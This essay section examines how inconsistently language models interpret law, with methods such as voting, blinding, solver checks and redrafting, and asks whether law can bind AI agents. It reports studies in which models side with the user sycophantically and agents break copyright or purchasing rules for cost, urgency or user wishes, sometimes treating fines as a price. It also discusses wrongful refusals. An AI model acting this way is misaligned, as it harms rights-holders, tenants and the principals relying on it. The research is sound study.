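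Here *C(k, j)* is the number of ways to choose *j* runs out of *k*. With five runs, the sum covers three, four and five votes for the bakery.

| One run favors the bakery | Majority of 5 favors it | Majority of 15 favors it | Two single runs differ | Two five-run votes differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 59% | 65% | 50% | 48% |
| 70% | 84% | 95% | 42% | 27% |
| 90% | 99% | Over 99.9% | 18% | 2% |

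Voting helps least in the closest cases. If each run has a 55% chance of favoring the bakery, it would take about 270 runs for the majority to favor the bakery 95% of the time. Even a five-run vote costs about five times as much as one answer.

In Yagubyan's grading experiment, a single run matched the majority verdict of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took about three runs, and reaching 95% took 11. These figures measure agreement with the model's own usual verdict, which may be wrong.

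Voting made little difference to accuracy in the contract tests by Zhang and colleagues, which included models from 2026. They sent each request twelve times and calculated the result of every possible three-answer vote. Across four models, voting changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points. These models seldom gave conflicting answers to the same request, so voting had little random variation to remove.

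Models whose answers vary more can gain more from majority voting. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that the majority answer from three runs was more accurate than the average single run. For DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3, it was also more accurate than the best of the three runs. Switching off random sampling made the answers repeatable but lowered accuracy.

### Why voting can entrench a bias

Majority voting also makes a wrong answer more stable if the model gives that answer in most runs. If the law favors the bakery but the model finds for it in only 30% of runs, a majority vote over five runs will favor it only 16% of the time.

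*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) shows this with GPT-OSS 120B, which graded coding work against lists of requirements. On about a fifth of the requirements, the model was wrong in most of its nine runs. For these requirements, a single run was right 10.5% of the time, a majority vote of five runs was right 4.4% of the time, and a majority vote of all nine was never right. The last result was inevitable, because the researchers had used the same nine runs to select these requirements. The single-run figure is more informative, since it shows that the model was wrong nearly every time.

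Voting can also widen the gap in how often two parties win. Suppose the bakery wins 55% of runs when its owner has one name and 45% when she has another. A vote over five runs raises the gap from 10 points to 19, and a vote over 101 runs raises it to about 69. If the two chances were 80% and 60%, a vote over 101 runs would nearly eliminate the gap, because the bakery would almost always win under either name, but the model's bias would remain and could still affect a closer case.

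Whether voting improves accuracy depends on how a model's errors are spread across cases. The first section compared a model that always gets the same 80 of 100 cases right with one that has an 80% chance of being right on every case. Taking the majority answer from five runs leaves the first model at 80% and raises the second to 94%. Two runs per case are enough to tell them apart, because the first model is right both times in 80% of cases and the second in only 64%. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) uses this kind of information to calculate limits on what voting can achieve.

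A vote among different models can correct an error that only one of them makes. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that model graders often make the same errors. In its main set of ten graders, the average correlation between errors was 0.21. The standard formula for correlated votes gives their value in independent graders:

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Among the most accurate models, the correlation was 0.56, even though they came from different companies. At that level, combining any number of models would be equivalent to using fewer than two independent ones. Of the combinations tested, mixing leading models with openly available ones gave the most accurate majority vote.

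### Averaging over wordings, orders and names

Averaging across different versions of a question can cancel an effect that pushes the answer in opposite directions. In the earlier example about Steve's GPS device, a preference for "yes" raised the probability of coverage to 65% under one wording and lowered it to 45% under another. The average, 55%, is what the facts alone would have given. Similarly, if the bakery wins 70% of runs when its argument comes first and 50% when it comes second, its average is 60%.

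The same procedure works for names. If the bakery wins 80% of runs under one owner's name and 60% under another's, a system that always runs both versions gives either owner a 70% chance of winning. The name then can't affect the outcome, though the outcome can still vary by chance.

The tester should average the probabilities or pool all the votes before choosing a winner. Taking a separate majority for each wording of Steve's question would produce one verdict for coverage and one against, and would discard the difference in strength between them.

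Averaging over two wordings, two orders and two names means testing eight versions, so five runs of each would take 40 requests. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all the versions share. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, voting over three setups raised accuracy by 0.19 to 1.11 points on 30 contract statements. Results were mixed on another 93 statements, where accuracy fell by 1.02 points for Jev and rose by 0.36 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

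### Hiding who the user is

Deleting an irrelevant detail is often simpler than averaging over its possible values. Christian and Mazor (2026) compared deletion with instructions to ignore the detail in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They wrote 60 disputes about matters such as inheritance, loans and custody, with an account from each side. GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model always received both accounts in full and had to pick a side in one word. Only the order of the accounts and the label marking the user's account changed.

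Both models strongly favored the user. For GPT-4.1, the label shifted the preference for a given side by 9.34 on the log-odds scale. In an otherwise even dispute, a shift of that size would make the model side with the user about 99% of the time. The models were not deciding what the law required and could not reason before answering, so the effect on legal conclusions may be smaller.

Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore which side was the user's, or to answer as if it didn't know, reduced its bias toward the user but did not remove it. Telling it not to be sycophantic made it favor the other side. The small Qwen model still strongly favored the user under all three instructions.

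Christian and Mazor then gave each model the verdict of a second copy of itself, which had received the same accounts labeled "Person D" and "Person Q". Supplying this blinded verdict reduced the bias more than any instruction did. But some bias remained, as GPT-4.1 followed the blinded verdict 83% of the time when that verdict favored the user and 76% when it did not. A program could avoid this by returning the blinded verdict directly. It could then request advice for the user's side separately.

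Deletion also has limits. In a related test about race and gender, GPT-4.1 often left gendered pronouns in the text it prepared for the blinded copy. Some details also have to stay because they are legally relevant. A custody dispute may depend on who has been caring for the child, and that fact may reveal which parent is the mother.

### Asking what the answer would be under the opposite assumption

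Another way to counter the user's influence is to make the model consider the opposite suggestion. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tested this on 500 debatable yes-or-no questions. They added a remark that suggested an answer but gave no evidence, such as "It is certainly the case", or the same remark with "not". Their score compares how often a model answers "yes" after each remark:

S = log₁₀ (share of "yes" after a push toward yes ÷ share of "yes" after a push toward no)

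A score of 0 means the remark made no difference on average, and a score of 1 means "yes" was ten times as common after the push toward yes. The researchers gave the models ten worked examples with these five steps:

1. State what the user's remark suggests.
2. Say what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite.
3. Answer from general knowledge.
4. Answer as if the user had made no assumption.
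5. Weigh these and give a final answer.

When the remark expressed certainty, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40, a ratio of about 25 to 1, to 0.02. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, still scored 0.37. Claude Haiku 4.5 overcorrected to −0.37, meaning "yes" was more than twice as common after a push toward no as after a push toward yes. Simply telling models not to be sycophantic was less reliable, and it made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic.

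A model could also score 0 by always giving the same answer. The researchers checked for this and found a reasonable mix of "yes" and "no" in the models' answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to real evidence for or against a claim.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from considering the opposite, because models given the plain instruction had to answer in one word, while those given the five steps also had examples and room to reason. The questions weren't legal, but the method would be easy to adapt to legal ones. If the user writes "I work for Denton", in the second step the model would consider what its answer would be if the user worked for the bakery. The extra text makes each answer slower and more expensive, but the method needs only one request.

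### Training for equal answers

A developer can also train a model to treat equivalent questions alike. This takes a one-time effort and doesn't raise the price of each answer, but the method is only available to those who can retrain the model.

In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of questions that differed only in the user's gender. The model answered both versions several times and received a higher reward when its answers were informative and similar across the pair. The test questions asked for advice on jobs and investments.

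The experiment measured similarity using entropy, which here reflects how varied the symbols in a text are. Before training, the average entropy of job advice was 4.56 for men and 4.62 for women. Afterward, it was 4.56 for both. Neither the original gap nor the one for investment advice was statistically significant, so there was little inconsistency for the training to remove.

Entropy also doesn't measure which party wins. "Harlow wins and Denton loses" has the same entropy as "Denton wins and Harlow loses" because both contain the same letters. A legal version would have to compare the winners instead of the entropy. It would also need pairs with a material difference and a reward for changing the answer correctly. Otherwise, the model could earn a perfect score by always finding for the defendant.

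### Splitting the question

Under the ten-day clause, a user could ask the model separately when delivery was due and when the oven arrived, then let ordinary software count the days. This leaves the model fewer chances to make a mistake. Splitting the question helps less with the "unreasonably late" clause, because one of the smaller questions would still be whether the delay was unreasonable.

The National Law Review article on the 1,000-run tests recommends giving a model one task per prompt, because the models were more consistent on simpler tasks. But the study did not take a complex task, split it and compare the final conclusions. A longer task can be less consistent even if splitting it would not help, because it has more parts that can differ. If each of four parts is independently consistent 90% of the time, all four will be consistent only about 66% of the time.

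Separate requests can also produce contradictory answers, as they did with GPT-5.4 in the earlier test on legal deadlines. Combining splitting with voting creates another problem. Suppose the bakery wins only if the delay was unreasonable and the bakery had not already accepted it.

| | Was the delay unreasonable? | Had the bakery not accepted it? | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Yes | Yes | Bakery |
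| Run 2 | Yes | No | Denton |
| Run 3 | No | Yes | Denton |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Denton |

The majority answers to the two questions imply that the bakery wins, but Denton won two of the three runs. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox. A user who decided whether to count answers or verdicts after seeing the runs could choose the winner, so the user has to decide in advance.

### LexGuard: a model that proposes and a solver that checks

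LexGuard, the system that Chen and colleagues built for Chinese criminal law, combines language models with a solver, software that tests whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. The language models help translate each statute into formal conditions covering, for example, the act, the intent and the harm. For a new case, one model acts as prosecutor and another as defense lawyer, and each extracts facts and proposes statutes. The solver then rejects any statute whose conditions the facts don't meet.

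In one example, a man sold 2 grams of methamphetamine. The solver tried the rules from most to least severe, rejected those for larger quantities and serious circumstances, and arrived at a maximum of three years in prison. The defendant's gender or wealth can't affect this step because the formal conditions don't include either as a variable.

But the solver relies on facts that the models supply. The judgment in this example mentioned earlier administrative detentions and compulsory drug treatment, and it described an arrest. Both models nevertheless listed previous convictions and a voluntary surrender. The solver reasoned correctly from these false facts, applying the provision on repeat offenders, which calls for a heavier punishment, and treating the surrender as grounds for a lighter one.

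The researchers compared LexGuard with GPT-5.2, the model it is built on, and with two versions of GPT-5.2 that had better prompts.

| Result | GPT-5.2 | With reasoning steps | With examples | LexGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the right statutes after a material change | 69% | 71% | 74% | 77% |
| Same statutes after a misleading addition | 6% | 4% | 7% | 26% |
| Right both before and after a misleading addition | 1% | 1% | 2% | 16% |

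The second row shows invariance. LexGuard's score means that answers still changed in about three-quarters of cases with misleading text. The measure is strict, since adding or dropping one statute counts as a change. The researchers also did not subtract the rate at which answers change when the same prompt is repeated, so some answers might have changed without the misleading text.

The solver seems essential. Without it, the score for choosing the right specific statutes fell from 79 to 61, below the 70 that GPT-5.2 scored on its own. For each case, the full system made about ten model calls, took 107 seconds and cost 8 cents.

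LexGuard doesn't cover case law or open-ended standards. A programmer could add a condition called "unreasonable delay", but a language model would have to decide whether it was met, and that decision could be as unstable as the original verdict.

### Interpretive rules and clearer drafting

When instability comes from ambiguous words, a court or company can tell the model how to read them, or a drafter can replace them. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches on principles that Anthropic had written for training its models, not on actual statutes.

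In the first experiment, five open models judged whether replies in 5,000 real chatbot conversations complied with a principle. The researchers measured disagreement with entropy, this time calculated from the verdicts. Entropy is 0 when all five models agree, 0.72 when they split 4 to 1 and 0.97 when they split 3 to 2. The researchers then took the five principles that caused the most disagreement and told every model to follow the same interpretive rule. They tried 12 rules, most adapted from those American judges use.

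| Principle (shortened) | No interpretive rule | Most helpful rule | Least helpful rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize equality and protection from discrimination | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Minimize unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

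For each principle, the best of the 12 rules reduced disagreement by 25% to 33%, but the best rule varied. Treating anything not mentioned as deliberately excluded worked best for the first and last principles and worst for the second. The table may overstate the benefit, because the best rules were selected after the results were known.

The choice of interpretive rule can decide the case, even if the rule adds only a few sentences to the prompt. An instruction to apply the exact words of the oven contract favors the bakery, while an instruction to follow the clause's purpose might favor Denton, since the late delivery didn't delay anything. Neither instruction is justified just because it makes the answers agree more often.

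In the second experiment, He and colleagues had a model redraft five principles so that one judging model would reach the same verdict under all 12 interpretive rules. Disagreement scores, which had ranged from 0.27 to 0.41, fell to between 0.02 and 0.10. For example, "minimize overall threats to humanity" scored 0.41, and its redraft, "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", scored 0.03.

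Seven people checked whether the new versions kept the original meaning. Most accepted the redrafts behind these figures, but other attempts changed the meaning badly. One method turned a principle about reducing long-term risks to humanity into a requirement that every reply include a "safety-promoting song or rhyme". It is easy to agree on whether a reply contains a rhyme, but that has little to do with the principle's purpose.

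Even an accepted redraft can change what a principle requires. One principle required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, but the new version only prohibits promoting or condoning it. A soup recipe clearly satisfies the new version, while readers could disagree about whether it satisfies the old one. Some of the added consistency probably comes from requiring less. People who draft contracts face the same choice when they replace "unreasonably late" with "more than ten days late". The number is easier to apply but will sometimes give a result that neither side would have wanted.

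### Abstaining or reporting the split

A system can also decline to name a winner when its runs disagree. Suppose it answers only if at least four of five runs agree. If each run favors the bakery 70% of the time, the system answers in 56% of attempts, and 94% of those answers favor the bakery. If each run favors it 55% of the time, the system answers in 39% of attempts, and about a third of those answers favor Denton. Requiring more runs to agree would make the answers more consistent, but the system would answer less often.

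Whether a model should decline to answer when its runs disagree depends on how much harm not answering would do. A law firm can pass the question to a lawyer, but a court must eventually decide. The court could rule against the side with the burden of proof whenever the runs are split, but an unstable model would then systematically favor the side without that burden.

Reporting the split preserves more information. In the Colorado dispute over criminal records, a lawyer could learn that GPT-4o's 20 runs divided 12 to 8, which a single confident memo would not show. The split describes only the model, so it does not mean a 60% chance of winning in court. Even as an estimate of the model's tendency, the 60% figure has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points.

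Neither approach catches errors that a model makes every time, such as the five that Gemini 3.5 Flash made in the contract tests by Zhang and colleagues.

### When stability makes every answer wrong

Methods that make a model's conclusions more stable can also make them wrong more often. Suppose 100 tenants have equally valid claims to their deposits, and a model finds for the tenant in 40% of runs. If each tenant asks once, about 40 get the right answer. If each takes the majority answer from five runs, about 32 do. With a temperature of 0, identical wording and software that makes the output fully repeatable, the model might find for the landlord all 100 times, which would treat the tenants equally but give them all the wrong advice.

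A stability score would improve at each step, so a developer also has to check accuracy and legal sensitivity on cases with known answers before adopting a method. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* uses a small set of trusted answers to choose between voting methods. Feng and colleagues used trial runs to choose between voting and a single model call, and their choice did better than the alternative on 120 new items.

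Hard cases may have no known answers to check against. If the law permits either result, a method that makes a model always favor Denton under the "unreasonably late" clause can't be shown to be wrong. But the method would settle the question for everyone who asked that model, even though no court had decided it and no buyer had been able to argue the other side.

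## Can unstable interpretation of the law constrain an AI agent?

A law can constrain an agent that interprets it inconsistently, but mostly where the answer is clear. Where the law calls for judgment, the same agent may refuse an action in one run and take it in the next, and even a small error rate adds up over a long task. In the tests published so far, though, agents more often failed to check the law at all, or mentioned a rule and then broke it, so unstable interpretation does not seem to have been the main problem.

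### The proposal for law-following agents

An AI agent takes actions, such as buying supplies or sending messages, instead of only answering questions. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers design agents to serve their users but refuse unlawful actions, even when the user orders them. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever that benefits their users on balance. In one of their scenarios, an agent blackmails a teenager who has made money on cryptocurrency. In another, a president has military agents kill a political rival. They think the case for law-following agents is strongest in government, where immunity rules often protect officials and the state from lawsuits.

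Existing law imposes no duties on software. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) compares telling an AI to follow the law with telling a cow to do so, and therefore proposes giving agents legal duties without rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) looks for precedents for duties without rights, including one in Spanish law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes a simpler option in which agents follow the rules that would bind a human in their place, whether or not those rules legally apply to them. The survey treats obedience to law as a minimum that other safeguards should supplement.

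O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how an agent should handle legal uncertainty. If it relied on its own reading of the law, it might act on eccentric conclusions or find no answer. It could instead predict how a court would rule, as American federal courts sometimes do when a question of state law is unsettled. But many rules that bind the government never reach a court, and the prediction must not factor in the chance of bribing a judge or hiding evidence. The agent should probably consult human lawyers in some situations, but asking them every legal question would make it too slow.

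They would also let agents take some legal risks. Suppose an agent may act if it puts the chance of illegality below 20%. If its estimates in three runs are 15%, 18% and 24%, it acts twice and refuses once, although nothing has changed.

The proposal mainly concerns future agents that match human experts at any computer task, and it assumes that their legal reasoning will be reasonably reliable by then. As evidence of progress, it cites GPT-4 applying legal rules correctly 82% of the time on the LegalBench tests. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop about the proposal, adds that GPT-5 scores almost 20 points higher than GPT-3.5 on the same tests. These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show whether a model would interpret the same law the same way each time.

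### The argument from predictability

The case against relying on such agents can be set out in four steps:

1. Law limits conduct only if people can foresee how it will apply.
2. A law-following agent obeys the law as its model reads it.
3. That reading varies with chance, with wording and with what the user wants.
4. The law therefore limits the agent less than its text suggests.

The idea behind the first step has a long history in legal philosophy. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Lon Fuller described eight ways in which a ruler can fail to make law, such as keeping the rules secret or making rules that contradict each other. The eighth is a mismatch between the rules a government has declared and what its officials do, so that people can no longer learn what to expect by reading the rules.

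An AI agent that checks whether its own actions are legal is in some ways like an official. A tenant can read the law on deposits but can't know how the landlord's AI agent will apply it on a given day. But Fuller's requirement concerns officials. A private landlord who misreads the law breaks it, and the tenant can go to court, which should apply the declared rule. The comparison is much closer for a government agent that denies someone a benefit, because its decision is an official action. Unstable interpretation is therefore most troubling in government, where O'Keefe and colleagues most want agents to follow the law.

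The "only if" in the first step is too strong. Fuller treated his requirements as matters of degree and thought that only a total failure of one of them would leave a society without law. An uncertain rule can also make people more careful, since they may avoid anything it might prohibit. A more accurate claim is that law guides conduct to the extent that people can foresee its application.

The second step assumes that only the model's reading of the law can stop the agent from acting. But a company could write ordinary software that blocks any purchase from an uncertified supplier, however the model reads the rule. This works for a rule, but not for a standard such as "reasonable care".

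Earlier sections support the third step for hard cases, where models changed their conclusions between identical runs, after rewording and under pressure from users. Models also often disagree with each other when rules are broad. In Princeton CITP's *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, models failed to reach consensus on more than half of the tested scenarios for 20 of 56 rules written to guide AI systems. However, this result measures differences between models rather than changes in one model's conclusions, and many statutes are more precise than these rules.

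The conclusion therefore holds only for the parts of the law that a model interprets inconsistently. If a model recognizes blackmail every time, the law against blackmail limits the model's actions about as much as its wording implies.

### What changes when the model acts

Suppose the law lets a landlord deduct the cost of damage from a deposit, but not the cost of ordinary wear. A landlord has an AI agent settle departing tenants' deposits and tells it to "keep what we reasonably can".

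The agent has to establish the facts before it can apply the law. In most of the experiments described so far, a researcher wrote the facts. Here the agent looks at photographs of an apartment and notes, "Carpet damaged, needs replacing." By writing "damaged", it has already decided the question it later considers, which is whether the law allows a deduction. The tenant would lose the money even if the agent's reading of the law were perfectly stable.

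Agents also make countless choices that no human reviews or approves (*How to Count AIs*, 2026). For each tenant, the agent must decide what counts as damage, how much the repair should cost and what to write in the letter. A lawyer who asks a model for advice at least reads the answer before acting on it.

Finally, the agent works for someone who wants the money. Models tend to shift toward a user's side in conversation, and an agent has the user's goal in its instructions throughout the task. An agent that decides an action is unlawful can also reconsider the question, much as a lawyer can reword a prompt until the model gives the desired answer.

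### How small errors add up

Suppose 100 tenants have left nothing but ordinary wear, so every deduction would be unlawful. The agent has a 2% chance of wrongly approving a deduction in each case. If the decisions are independent, the chance that it wrongs at least one tenant is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The 2% applies only to decisions in which the agent could break the law. If 95 of the tenants had caused damage and only five had left ordinary wear, the chance of at least one unlawful deduction would be about 10%, so a long task is not necessarily risky.

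The decisions may also depend on each other. If the agent writes in its notes that faded paint counts as damage, it will probably apply that reading to every apartment with faded paint. The next table keeps the 2% error rate but changes how many decisions share a reading.

| How the decisions are related | Chance of at least one error | Tenants wronged when there is an error |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 are independent | 87% | About 2 |
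| Each group of ten shares a reading | 18% | About 11 |
| All 100 share a reading | 2% | 100 |

Every row averages two wronged tenants per 100. Shared readings make an error less likely in any one task, but much larger and easier to find when it occurs. A landlord who checked ten of the 100 settlements would be certain to come across the error in the last row, but would miss two scattered errors about 81% of the time.

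The same arithmetic applies to excessive caution. If an agent has a 2% chance of wrongly refusing each lawful step, independent of the other steps, it has an 87% chance of stopping at least once in a lawful task of 100 steps. A developer who lowers one error rate by making the agent more or less cautious will often raise the other.

### Do agents obey the law during tasks?

Most tests of agents score only the finished work. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) argues that this encourages agents to neglect rules that nobody measures, and introduces a test that tracks their conduct throughout a task.

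*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) gave 11 models commercial design tasks, such as choosing the main photograph for a web page. Half of the 200 available photographs were in the public domain and half were copyrighted. The two sets looked alike, so an agent had to open a file's copyright notice to tell which it was. A group of 176 people without legal training did equivalent tasks. The table shows how often people and three of the models chose a copyrighted photograph, averaged over the three kinds of task.

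| The user's request | People | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mention copyright | 36% | 38% | 40% | 50% |
| Asks for respect for copyright | 2% | 11% | 13% | 25% |
| Is urgent | 36% | 40% | 43% | 54% |
| Is urgent and dismisses licensing | 48% | 21% | 26% | 66% |

When the request didn't mention copyright, Llama 4 Scout did no better than choosing at random, which would produce a violation about half the time. Hui and colleagues examined 100 violations by three models and found that in about 45 the agent had never opened the copyright notice. In about 25, it had seen the notice but lost track of it or explained it away, for example by assuming that the user had already secured the rights to any file in the project folder. A photograph the company had paid for could carry the same notice, but the agent had no evidence of a license and did not ask.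 It knowingly put the user's wishes ahead of copyright in only about ten cases.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested an even simpler rule. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing agent and had to choose a printer toner supplier. A state regulation required environmentally certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the prompt stated the requirement and mentioned no fine, ten of the models chose a certified supplier in every run.

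Some models complied less often when the prompt added an unlikely audit and a small fine of $2,400, exactly the amount the company would save by breaking the rule. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4's from 100% to 48%, while five models stayed at 100%. Gemini and Gemma seem to have treated the small fine as the price of breaking the rule. Gemini's compliance returned to 100% when the fine was large and an audit likely.

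The study reports overall compliance of 43.5% to 89.5%, depending on the model, but those figures include prompts that did not clearly require anything. One version described the rule as not mandatory. Another, as quoted in the paper, mentioned a regulation covering such purchases but not what it required. Buying from an uncertified supplier under these prompts may have been lawful, or at least an understandable mistake.

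Gemma 4's 48% is the clearest sign of instability, because the model obeyed a plain rule in about half of its identical runs. Even so, the agents rarely misread the rule; they usually acknowledged it and then put cost, speed or a manager's wishes first. Across all prompts and models, their stated reasons mentioned the regulation in 96% of more than 6,700 violations.

Deadlines had very different effects in the two studies. An urgent request raised copyright violations by only a few points. In the purchasing test, with the vaguer wording and a small fine, it reduced every model's compliance to 9% or less. Even when the prompt also told the agents to obey all laws whatever the user asked, only Qwen 3.5 returned to 100%, and none of the others exceeded 45%. The effects probably differed because certified suppliers took at least a week to deliver and the others took two or three days, whereas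 a lawful photograph was as quick to use as an unlawful one. Time pressure may matter most when obeying the law would mean missing the deadline.

Giving an agent the text of the law may not help much either. In *EU-Agent-Bench*, seven models from 2025 acted lawfully in only 38% to 55% of runs, although the requests were harmless. Adding the relevant EU provisions and an instruction to comply made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The result is uncertain because the researchers discarded runs in which a model did not use the necessary tool, which were about 70% of runs in the worst-affected category.

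None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, which may do better. The purchasing test, with 25 runs per prompt, was also too small to rule out rare errors.

### Most everyday legal questions are easy

An agent that orders toner or schedules meetings rarely faces a legal question on which judges would disagree. Newer models mostly give consistent answers to clear contract questions, and the crimes that worry O'Keefe and colleagues most, such as murder and extortion, are not borderline. This is the best-supported objection to the argument from predictability. Unstable interpretation need not prevent a law from stopping the worst conduct.

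But it does not show that agents will obey the law. The certification rule was about as easy as a legal rule can be, and some models still broke it to save money. Hard questions can also be numerous even if few decisions raise them. If only 1% of an agent's 1,000 daily decisions raise a hard question, it faces ten a day, perhaps without recognizing them.

### People also obey uncertain law

Human employees misread laws, cut corners and disagree about what is reasonable, yet law still guides most of what they do. A fair test would compare agents with the people they might replace. The copyright study made this comparison and found that people and the better models were about equally careless when the request didn't mention copyright.

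A reminder helped people more. With one, they chose a copyrighted photograph about 2% of the time, compared with 10% for the best model. But each combination of task and request had only about 15 people, so the gap between them and the best models could be partly due to chance. When the user dismissed licensing concerns, people did worse than all seven proprietary models. Hui and colleagues suggest that even a dismissive mention of licenses may have acted as a copyright reminder for those models. The evidence partly supports the objection, since the agents were not uniformly less lawful than people, but a widely used model repeats its mistakes for every company that relies on it.

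### Liability can still deter

An AI agent can't go to prison, but tenants can sue the landlord who uses it. If losing is expensive enough, the landlord has a reason to choose a more reliable agent or check its work. This holds even if the agent reads the law inconsistently, as long as the landlord can foresee paying for its mistakes.

The incentive may be too weak when the harms are small. Suppose the agent wrongly keeps $200 from two of every 100 tenants, each of those two has a 10% chance of suing, and a tenant who sues wins $600. The landlord gains $400 and pays $120 on average, so the errors are profitable. Large enough awards or frequent enough claims would make them unprofitable.

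According to the workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues, liability makes insured companies safer only if insurers can price the risk accurately or help reduce it, and insurers do not seem to have managed this in cybersecurity. Participants disagreed about how well liability would work for private companies, but few disputed that it would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials. *How to Count AIs* argues that the law will need to reward and punish AI systems directly, which requires a way to tell one from another.

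The purchasing test provides limited evidence that deterrence works. Large fines restored Gemini's compliance, and under the vaguer wording, news that another company had been fined raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92%. But an agent that obeys only when the expected fine is high enough is close to what O'Keefe and colleagues call a henchman.

### An agent can stop or ask

If an agent's readings of the law disagree, it can pause and consult a person. Suppose it makes a deduction only when it judges the deduction lawful on two independent readings. A 2% error rate then falls to 0.04%, and the chance of at least one unlawful deduction among the 100 tenants falls from 87% to about 4%. If the agent also misjudges 2% of lawful deductions as unlawful on each reading, it will interrupt the landlord about four times per 100 lawful deductions, which seems reasonable for that reduction in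 risk.

Some evidence suggests that double-checking helps agents follow the law. When Okamoto and colleagues had the user ask an agent to double-check its choice, agents mostly kept their lawful choices and often changed unlawful ones to lawful ones. The exception was GLM 4.7 Flash, which tended to keep its unlawful choices and abandoned some of its lawful ones.

Disagreement between readings is an unreliable sign of error, though, because some errors don't cause any. If the agent's notes describe ordinary wear as damage, two readings of those notes will both support the deduction. If an agent never opens a copyright notice, there are no readings to compare. To catch such errors, the developer would have to require a check before certain actions, whether or not the agent has doubts. For example, a program could block the publication of any photograph without a recorded license, and require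 original photographs and a person's approval before a landlord's AI agent keeps any part of a deposit.

### The cost of a single fixed reading

A developer could also try to remove the instability by giving every agent the same official interpretation. Tenants could then foresee what the landlord's agent would do, which would address much of Fuller's concern. But someone would have to choose that interpretation. The workshop report raises the questions of whether an agent should follow a law's wording or its purpose, and how it should resolve trade-offs between consumers and companies. Such choices can determine who wins, as in the oven dispute.

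Strict obedience could also change a law's practical effect. Legislators sometimes write broad rules on the assumption that officials will enforce them selectively. The workshop report cites European data-protection law, where constant automated monitoring could give force to rules that authorities now rarely enforce. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents should probably not obey every law perfectly, partly because legal systems need some disobedience to develop.

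A reading that binds every agent would also concentrate power. If one trial judge could change how all agents interpret a law, that judge's mistakes would spread immediately. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to panels of randomly chosen judges.

It is also unclear which country's law the reading should come from. The survey by Kolt and colleagues lists the places where the agent operates, where its servers are and where its developer or user is located, and these may all differ. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) objects that proposals of this kind rely heavily on the common-law relationship between an agent and the person it serves, and leave out civil, religious and customary law. An agent that handles deposits in several countries would need more than one official reading and would have to decide correctly which one applied.
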